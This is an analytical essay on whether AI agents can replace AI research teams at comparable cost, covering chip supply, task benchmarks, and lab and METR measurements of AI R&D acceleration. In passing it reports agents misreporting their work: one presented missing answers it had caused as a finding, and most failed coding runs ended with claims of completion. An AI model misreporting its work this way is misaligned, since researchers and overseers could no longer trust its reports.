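Chips could become scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The figure depends on how much text the model has to read for each request, and it is lowest for long requests, which are typical of agents. Demand at current prices was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

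Those ranges overlap too much to show a shortage, but the trends point towards one, because capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold. Epoch AI therefore expected the price of tokens from large models to rise, while everyday users moved to smaller models that would soon be as good as the current best. The demand growth figure is less certain because it comes from total token counts that mix large and small models.

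More recent figures for supply growth are somewhat higher. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI built a separate index for inference because chips can improve more at running models than their raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But even supply that grew 4.6 times a year would not keep up with demand that grew tenfold.

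A chip shortage would affect the threshold by raising the price of chips, not by leaving too few of them. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, though delays in building data centres could hold some of it back. A laboratory that wanted 10,000 artificial researchers would need a tiny share of that hardware, but it would still have to outbid other buyers for the chips or give up the income from renting out its own.

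Subsidies are another reason for doubt, because a supplier that charges less than its costs can later raise the price. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer who ran 100 agents at about $13,000 each for the month, far more than any flat subscription charges. An optimised set-up would have cost about $3,000 per agent. That is $156,000 or $36,000 a year, so an agent might cost as much as a well-paid employee or much less, depending on how carefully its owner runs it.

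It is hard to know how much of the measured fall in prices comes from suppliers accepting lower profits or losses. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis considered shrinking profit margins and found no clear evidence that they explained the fall, but it did not model them. Ending a subsidy would raise prices only once. If prices doubled and then kept falling tenfold a year, the increase would delay parity by less than four months. A lasting slowdown from a tenfold to a threefold fall each year would more than double the wait.

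Demand for the newest model could cause a slowdown of that kind at the top of the market. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued OpenAI researchers' agent use at the prices customers pay. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's use rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. Use rose fastest from late July, and Willison's best guess is that staff gained access at that point to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

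If that guess is right, OpenAI's researchers responded to a better model by using far more AI rather than doing the same work for less. We can't infer the cost per task from their spending, because they may simply have given the AI many more tasks. But it does suggest that laboratories will pay heavily for the newest model while older abilities get cheap. A team's work might get harder as the field advances, so that only the newest model can ever do all of it. In that case, the relevant price is the frontier cost per task, and the AI might keep costing 20 times as much as the team for years. For a thief who wants only what the team could do on the day of the theft, the relevant price would still be the price of fixed performance.

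## What task benchmarks measure instead

A cost clause matters only once some AI system can do all of a team's work. A laboratory could test this by giving a system a team's job for a year, but the result would come too late for protections that should already have been in place. Laboratories therefore use task benchmarks instead.

Developers can compare their models on the same benchmark, and a laboratory can run it on an unfinished model, months before release. Benchmarks are also cheap. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists budgets for a dozen benchmarks, from about $1 to about $466. The highest is slightly less than the cost of one hour of work by a researcher who costs her employer $950,000 a year, or about $475 an hour.

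### What a fixed set of tasks leaves out

A benchmark task usually starts after somebody has decided what needs doing. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines three benchmarks based on professional work. In each, the agent gets one written request and works alone, unable to ask what the client meant or show anyone a draft before handing in its results. Two of the three supply only the documents the task requires, whereas an office worker has to find them among many others. None includes the employer's wider policies and plans.

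Research poses a further difficulty because choosing the problem is part of the job. An agent can raise a score by trying one change after another, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that it cannot use this method to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise that it should start again.

Benchmarks also become less challenging as models improve. APEX-Agents, by the company Mercor, consists of tasks in banking, consulting and law that take an expert about two hours. The best score was 30 per cent in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later listed a top score of 75.5 per cent, on a revised set of tasks. Developers respond by writing harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes one that appeared in November, on which the best model scored 12 per cent. The gap between 75.5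 and 12 mostly reflects which tasks the designers picked, and neither number measures the share of a person's job that AI can do.

Training a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark may raise its score much more than its usefulness to a research team. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares some models to a pupil whose school teaches to the exam.

### From research engineering to freelance work

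RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, is the benchmark closest to the work in Google DeepMind's definition. Its seven machine learning research tasks each take a human engineer several hours, and it compares agents with human experts given the same amount of time. In one task, the agent must make a training program run faster. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than experts on AI research tasks when time was short but worse when it was long. Kirgis and colleagues list more recent experiments in which agents beat experts at improving small language models and at using weak models to train stronger ones. A program can score the results of all these tasks.

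METR's time horizons put tasks of different lengths on one scale. To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A simple version of the curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the model succeeds half the time. METR's first estimates, in March 2025, put the best model's horizon at about an hour, and horizons have grown considerably since.

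A model with a long horizon can still need constant checking. If its horizon is eight hours and b is 1, it completes 80 per cent of two-hour tasks but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes. A team that wanted to stop checking its AI's work would care more about the five-minute figure.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, measures performance in money rather than hours. It consists of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million, and a model is credited with the fee for each job it completes correctly. Each job therefore counts in proportion to its market price. The best model at the time scored about $400,000. The score does not subtract the cost of running the model, so it does not measure profit.

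*GDPval* covers a much wider range of jobs. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, and the average task takes about seven hours. Other professionals compare a model's work with a person's. The tasks don't include the back-and-forth of a real job. In 2025 GPT-5 won or tied 39 per cent of its comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74 per cent (60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties).

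The Remote Labor Index uses real jobs that clients commissioned. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, for which professionals earned more than $140,000 in total. The projects include animations, floor plans and web applications, and took professionals an average of 29 hours. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the one the client paid for, and the automation rate is the share of AI versions that pass.

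When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced the test, the best agent's rate was 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 the highest rate was 15.8 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise may come from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, while the later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent even with a longer time limit and more software, so better models probably explain much of the increase.

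In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the figure from Anthropic's published comparisons, which put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 per cent. The best score had therefore doubled about every three months for a year. It can double only once more, since the maximum is 100 per cent.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then applied it to newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, the kind of task AI agents still do badly. The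 AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be useful for comparing them, but not for deciding whether one has reached a fixed level.

Results on the same projects also give reason to doubt time horizons outside software. Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. Transcribing music is quick for a professional but still hard for AI, which can finish in minutes coding work that takes a person hours. A one-week horizon on coding tasks would therefore not mean that a model could do a week's work in every job.

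### Which benchmarks record cost

*GDPval* comes closest to testing a cost clause, because it prices the professional's time, the model's attempt and the review. METR has published model costs for time horizons on a separate chart, which Ord used. RE-Bench mainly compares people and agents given equal time, and Garikaparthi and colleagues give a budget of about $123 for it. SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index record what clients paid people.

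The Remote Labor Index also caps an agent's spending on each project, which allows a rough cost comparison with the freelancers, who charged about $600 on average. Dividing the cap by the share of projects that pass gives the maximum computing cost per accepted project.

| Model | Spending limit | Projects that pass | Maximum per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 |
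| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, if the limit was the same as for Fable 5 | $150 | 41.3% | $360 |

Agents often stop before they reach the limit, so the real figures are lower. But the table also understates the AI's cost, because it leaves out checking and assumes that a client could keep handing over new projects until one succeeded, when a real client has one project and needs it done. Suppose she tries the AI once, spends $40 on checking the result and hires a freelancer for $600 if it fails. With Fable 5, at the full $150, she would pay about $695 on average, more than hiring the freelancer straight away. With Fable 5.2 she would pay about $540. She might pay even less, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price per token than for the previous version.

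On these assumptions, it became worthwhile between July and November to try AI before a freelancer on the average project. AI still would not meet a replacement definition, because the freelancer does more than half of the projects.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. Hong and colleagues later extended the experiment to five kinds of work at the organisation, including graphic design and planning research. They marked the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

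Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because an employee who handed in such work would have to revise it. They also warn that 65 per cent does not mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A research team that believed this would have been worse off than if the agent had produced nothing.

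The researchers also removed one task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Removing tasks that AI has learned to do keeps the test useful, but if Epoch AI continues to do this, the score could stay at 65 per cent while AI takes over most of the organisation's original work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard for an employee. This is a small organisation's judgement of its own kind of work, and Google might set a different standard. Still, the test is closer to a replacement definition than any of the larger benchmarks, because it compares the models' work with what a particular employer accepts from its staff.

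### Two research questions that people had already answered

Kirgis and colleagues devised the "shadow evaluation" to test the open-ended research that benchmarks leave out. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded what the agent wrote.

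Other groups have sent AI-written papers to conferences under blind review, but acceptance depends heavily on luck. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

One of the two questions was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble the data it is suited to. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and full internet access. They could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

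Both papers clearly failed. On a scale of 1 to 6, the graders gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1. One grader, David Africa, called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few that didn't.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

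From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

- **Poor judgement about what a good paper needs.** The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data, then presented weak negative results as real findings.
- **Unimaginative responses to criticism.** The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly added caveats and made narrower claims.
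- **Failure to start again.** The agent working on tables gave up on six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but spent them on a paper arguing that the thing it had been looking for did not exist.
- **Poor use of time and money.** The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
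- **Forgetting instructions.** Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have ruled them out.

The researchers repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and most of the failures recurred. But the new agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

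Each of the first two agents used less than $1,500 worth of the model, far less than several researchers earn in the months a paper takes, so cost was not the obstacle. In terms of the ten-task job, the agents did the engineering tasks cheaply but could not do the few tasks that determine whether the result is worth having.

This result calls for caution, partly because it rests on two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who designed the test acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The test also required each agent to produce a paper, which may have pushed it towards writing up a negative result. Still, the scores were so low that grader bias probably doesn't explain them.

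The experiments' age is a bigger limitation, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Even then, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

A good grade would not have shown that AI could replace the original authors, either, because they had already found a question worth asking and written it out for the agent. A team at Google has to keep finding such questions itself and decide which answers to build on.

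### The same weaknesses under automatic scoring

*ResearchGym* tests similar abilities without human graders. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that had won recognition at leading conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, but left the data, the older methods and the scoring programs. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones, and it can check its score as it works.

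An agent using GPT-5 managed this in one of 15 runs. It completed only 26.5 per cent of the five problems' subtasks, and its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak ideas. These resemble the failures in the shadow evaluation, although this agent had a clear score to aim for and no human grader.

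The one success was impressive, because the agent beat the method in the original paper as well as the older ones. It shows that a model can sometimes do a piece of research, but it is unclear whether "sometimes" is enough for the word "can" in Google DeepMind's definition. A company that replaced a team would need the model to succeed regularly, or at least a cheap way to recognise the good runs. *ResearchGym* provides a scoring program that does this. At 10 to 20 dollars a run, one success in 15 costs 150 to 300 dollars. In research without such a program, somebody would have to read all 15 results to find the good one.

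Agents' own reports don't reliably show whether they finished the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

Like the shadow evaluation, *ResearchGym* used models that are no longer the best. A later test, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), suggests that at least one of the weaknesses has lasted. It covers 100 research tasks and catalogues 45 patterns of failure. In one case, the agent read a paper that described the right method, acknowledged it, and then chose a different approach of its own.

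### How RE-Bench stood in for Google's automation level

In November 2025, Google DeepMind assessed whether its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, could replace its research teams at comparable cost. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes the definition in full and concludes that the model could not, because its performance on RE-Bench was far below what the level would require.

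The testers used five of the seven tasks and left out two that need the internet. They allowed the model 32 hours per task, divided into 16 attempts of two hours. To see how much luck mattered, they ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew 16 of them at random and took the best score each time.

Counting the best attempt makes a large difference. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of reaching some score in one attempt, its chance of reaching it at least once in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. Counting the best attempt is reasonable when the agent can see its scores, since it could then choose that attempt itself. In one task the agent cannot see its scores, so the testers used the average.

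Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as earlier Gemini models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall result was still well below Google's alert threshold.

RE-Bench covers a small part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is very unlikely to be able to do the whole job. But a high score would not show that a model could, because it might do the engineering well and the research badly, as the agents in the shadow evaluation later did. The testers also limited the model's time instead of its cost, which was sensible while the model was so far from being able to do the work.

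A low score is less conclusive if "any team" means *some* team, because a model could do badly at these five tasks and still replace a team with an easier job.

Google also used the result to conclude that the model had not reached the acceleration level, reasoning that a model below the warning threshold for automation could not yet speed up AI progress substantially. This reasoning is less convincing because neither level implies the other. Google's report on Gemini 4 adds evidence from an internal benchmark.

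### When AI has the skill but could not do the job

Task benchmarks and tests of whole jobs can give opposite results for similar models. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74 per cent of *GDPval*'s tasks, but AI failed every task Ho gave it at Epoch AI. A capability level set at 70 per cent on *GDPval* would have been reached, although AI could not yet do the job of a researcher at a small organisation.

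The opposite mistake is to overlook a dangerous skill because the model can't do the whole job. In Google's cybersecurity tests of Gemini 3 Pro, one set of challenges required single steps of an attack, such as writing a program to exploit a known flaw, and the model solved 11 of the 12 hardest. Another set required a whole attack from start to finish, and the model solved none of the 13. A test of whether the model could replace a hacker would have shown no danger, even though the model might have been very useful to a hacker stuck on one of those single steps. Google judged that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the capability level itself, and kept its safeguards in place.

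AI research may have a similar weak point. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. Agents can already beat experts at improving some of these scores. If progress depends mostly on that work, AI could greatly speed up its own development even if it still could not write a paper that a conference would accept.

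## Measuring replacement and acceleration inside a laboratory

Laboratories have better evidence than benchmarks provide about how much AI research AI can do, because their own researchers use it every day. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published such findings, though they measured different things. The share of code that AI writes is the easiest to count, but it shows the least about whether AI can replace staff. The pace of AI progress matters most for safety and is the hardest to measure. Even a reliable figure for it would not show whether a laboratory could do without its staff.

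### Code written by AI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Such figures are easy to collect, but they cover only one task in the job. An engineer who tells Claude what to build, reads the result and sends it back twice has written none of the code, but the code still depends on her.

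People can write more code than before even when AI writes a high share of it, because the total can grow. If an engineer adds eight times as much code as she did in 2024 and AI writes 80 per cent of it, her own 20 per cent is 1.6 times what she wrote in 2024. AI's share would have to pass 87.5 per cent before she wrote less than she did then.

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

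Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, took a more optimistic view of the eightfold figure. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and tried several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree.

A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of useful code she has, if everything else she does stays the same. If she has eight times as much code and the average line is as useful as before, her output doubles, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If the average line is only a quarter as useful, she has twice as much useful code, and her output rises by 26 per cent.

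Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes are good evidence of what the model can do, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for four years. Counting them as four years of replaced labour would exaggerate how much of the staff's existing work AI had taken over.

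### What researchers say about their own speed

A laboratory can also survey its staff about their output across the whole job, not just code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which partly avoids the problem with the 800 fixes. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller.

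By October the reported gain was much larger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. On average, they estimated that Anthropic's strongest internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold.

It is hard to know what people mean when they report a productivity multiplier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out one literal meaning of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would be just as well off if it gave up AI and every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing that much. A respondent who is thinking of how fast she now writes code will give a much higher figure than one who is thinking of her whole week.

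Speed and value can also differ. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour on an analysis that would otherwise have taken six. If the analysis is worth only two hours of her time, she would not have done it without AI. She works six times as fast but gets only twice the value from her hour. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about speed and value separately, and warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. It had already criticised another survey, included in an earlier Anthropic risk report, for its small sample and its framing.

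Even an accurate speedup figure would show only part of what a replacement definition requires. If researchers were 12 times as fast with AI, the tasks it didn't help with could have taken up at most a twelfth of their original working time. But the laboratory might still need researchers for those tasks, which could include deciding which experiments to run and which results to believe.

### Timed experiments

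METR compared developers' impressions with measured times in a trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and METR could not have separated the effect of the tools from the differences between tasks.

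The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

The slowdown in the 2025 trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, which are far better. The developers also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which is more relevant to the surveys but isn't a large enough error to dismiss them. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in October, their true gain would still be about eightfold. Emoji votes may well be less accurate, but the trial can't show by how much.

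In February, METR (2026) reported that when it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This makes such trials harder to run as AI improves. Developers who gain most from AI have the most to lose by giving it up for half their tasks, so those who stay in the trial are likely to be the ones it helps least.

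If AI saved half of all developers 60 per cent of their time and the other half 10 per cent, the average saving would be 35 per cent. But if everyone in the first group refused to take part in an experiment, even a perfectly run one would find a saving of only 10 per cent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Time also became difficult to measure, because some developers now ran several AI agents at once. A developer might work on three tasks during the same two hours and finish them all. If each would have taken her an hour without AI, she has saved an hour in total. But timing each task separately would record two hours for each and make her look half as fast with AI as without it.

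The raw results gave some evidence of a speed-up. METR thought AI was likely helping developers more than it had a year before, based partly on conversations with participants, but described its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Even a perfect trial of this design measures uplift, because a person does every task in both groups. To test replacement, METR would have to compare people with AI working alone, on a fair sample of a team's tasks, and have the same reviewers judge the results without knowing whether a person or AI produced them. The people could keep their AI tools, so the trial would not deter those who refuse to work without them. Letting them keep the tools would also match Google DeepMind's wording of February 2025, which compared AI with humans who have AI tools.

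### Work that AI leads or finishes alone

OpenAI has published results that come closer to this. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents now complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex inference coding tasks. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

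For replacement, the weakest result matters more than the average. If a project needed one training-run check and one of the hard coding tasks, and success at one did not affect success at the other, agents would complete both without help only about 20 per cent of the time, so someone would have to be available for the rest. A team that mainly watches training runs would be much easier to replace than one that writes inference software, so the choice between "some team" and "every team" again matters.

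Udinmwen also reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million, about six times the $950,000 annual cost of employing the hypothetical researcher. That would be a good bargain if the agents did the work of ten people but not if they did the work of only one extra person, and the bill doesn't measure how much work they did.

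Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak model's results and the strong model's full ability. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. A group of AI agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. Two researchers who each cost $950,000 a year cost about $36,500 a week, so on this project the agents did better for about half the price, leaving aside the computing the humans used.

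The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. So Anthropic showed that AI can replace researchers at comparable cost for the part of a project after someone has defined success. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

To look for evidence about the other part, it also picked 129 moments from real working sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the human or the AI had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

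Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a win rate of 64 per cent does not mean that the model has better judgement than they do. The rise from 51 per cent is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments. The judge was itself a Claude model, and may rate suggestions like its own more highly. Still, choosing the next step is one of the tasks most likely to delay full automation, so even a rough measure of it is more useful here than a precise count of lines of code.

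In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This overall figure is one of the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. The measures are meant to show the public how fast AI is taking over its own development. Anthropic produced the first figures itself, but plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the access they need to monitor them.

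An AI system can lead a piece of work without "fully automating" it, just as a person can lead a project to which five others contribute. An engineer may still have to approve the result, for example. The 26 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic could dismiss a quarter of its researchers.

Any share of this kind also depends on how the assessor weights the work. If a month's work consists of 60 one-hour jobs and 40 forty-hour jobs, and AI leads all the short jobs and none of the long ones, it leads 60 per cent of the work by number of jobs but less than 4 per cent by hours. Weighted by importance, the share could be even lower, or much higher if one of the short jobs turned out to matter.

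Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data. Todd forecasts that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The first prediction is easier to believe than the second, because AI tends to take over the tasks that are easiest for it first, so a steady rise to 60 or 70 per cent is weak evidence about the last few per cent. But the results on next steps suggest that research judgement is improving too, and the data don't rule out Todd's date.

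### The pace of progress at Anthropic

None of these measures shows how fast AI itself is improving. Google DeepMind addressed that question in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" even though AI was automating some components of the work. Both can be true because, by Amdahl's law, a process goes only 1.4 times as fast even if AI does 30% of it instantly.

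At Anthropic, outside evaluators found a much larger effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the fullest account. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

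Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public evidence is a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. From October 2025, scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

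The index has to turn percentages on many different tests into one scale, and the method affects the answer. In outline, it assumes that a model with capability C scores

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73 per cent, and another to 88. The index therefore counts a rise of 23 points and a later rise of 15 points as equal progress. Someone who valued every percentage point equally would say that progress had slowed by a third.

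The right curve depends on how task difficulty varies within each benchmark, which nobody knows exactly. When METR varied its assumption about this, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models approach the maximum score, because a few points there represent a large gain in capability. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that limit.

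The estimate also depends on which models are included. It falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of about 1.7, before the data included the latest internal models. The internal models also make it less plausible that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at the old pace, as one could argue from public models alone.

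Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR thinks such factors probably played a large part in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls this estimate tentative, and Anthropic's staff do not agree on the figure.

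If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase and the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without it, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18), which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

The switch to reasoning models is another possible cause. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, in the middle of METR's reference period. If Anthropic's progress ran at a pace of 1 for the first 11 months of that period and 2.5 for the remaining 8, the average would be about 1.6. Progress that continued at 2.5 would then look about 1.5 times as fast as in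 the reference period, even though the pace had not changed since February 2025.

That example uses the middle of Epoch AI's range and leaves out the one-off jump that came with reasoning models. Including the jump would raise the earlier average and shrink the apparent acceleration, so the example probably does not explain all of METR's result. But it explains why METR lists an unusually slow reference period among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

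Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that the removed details could help other developers speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where it had relied on the redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

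There are some reasons to trust that judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evaluators' expectations are less likely to have biased it. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and halfway through the evaluation it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable.

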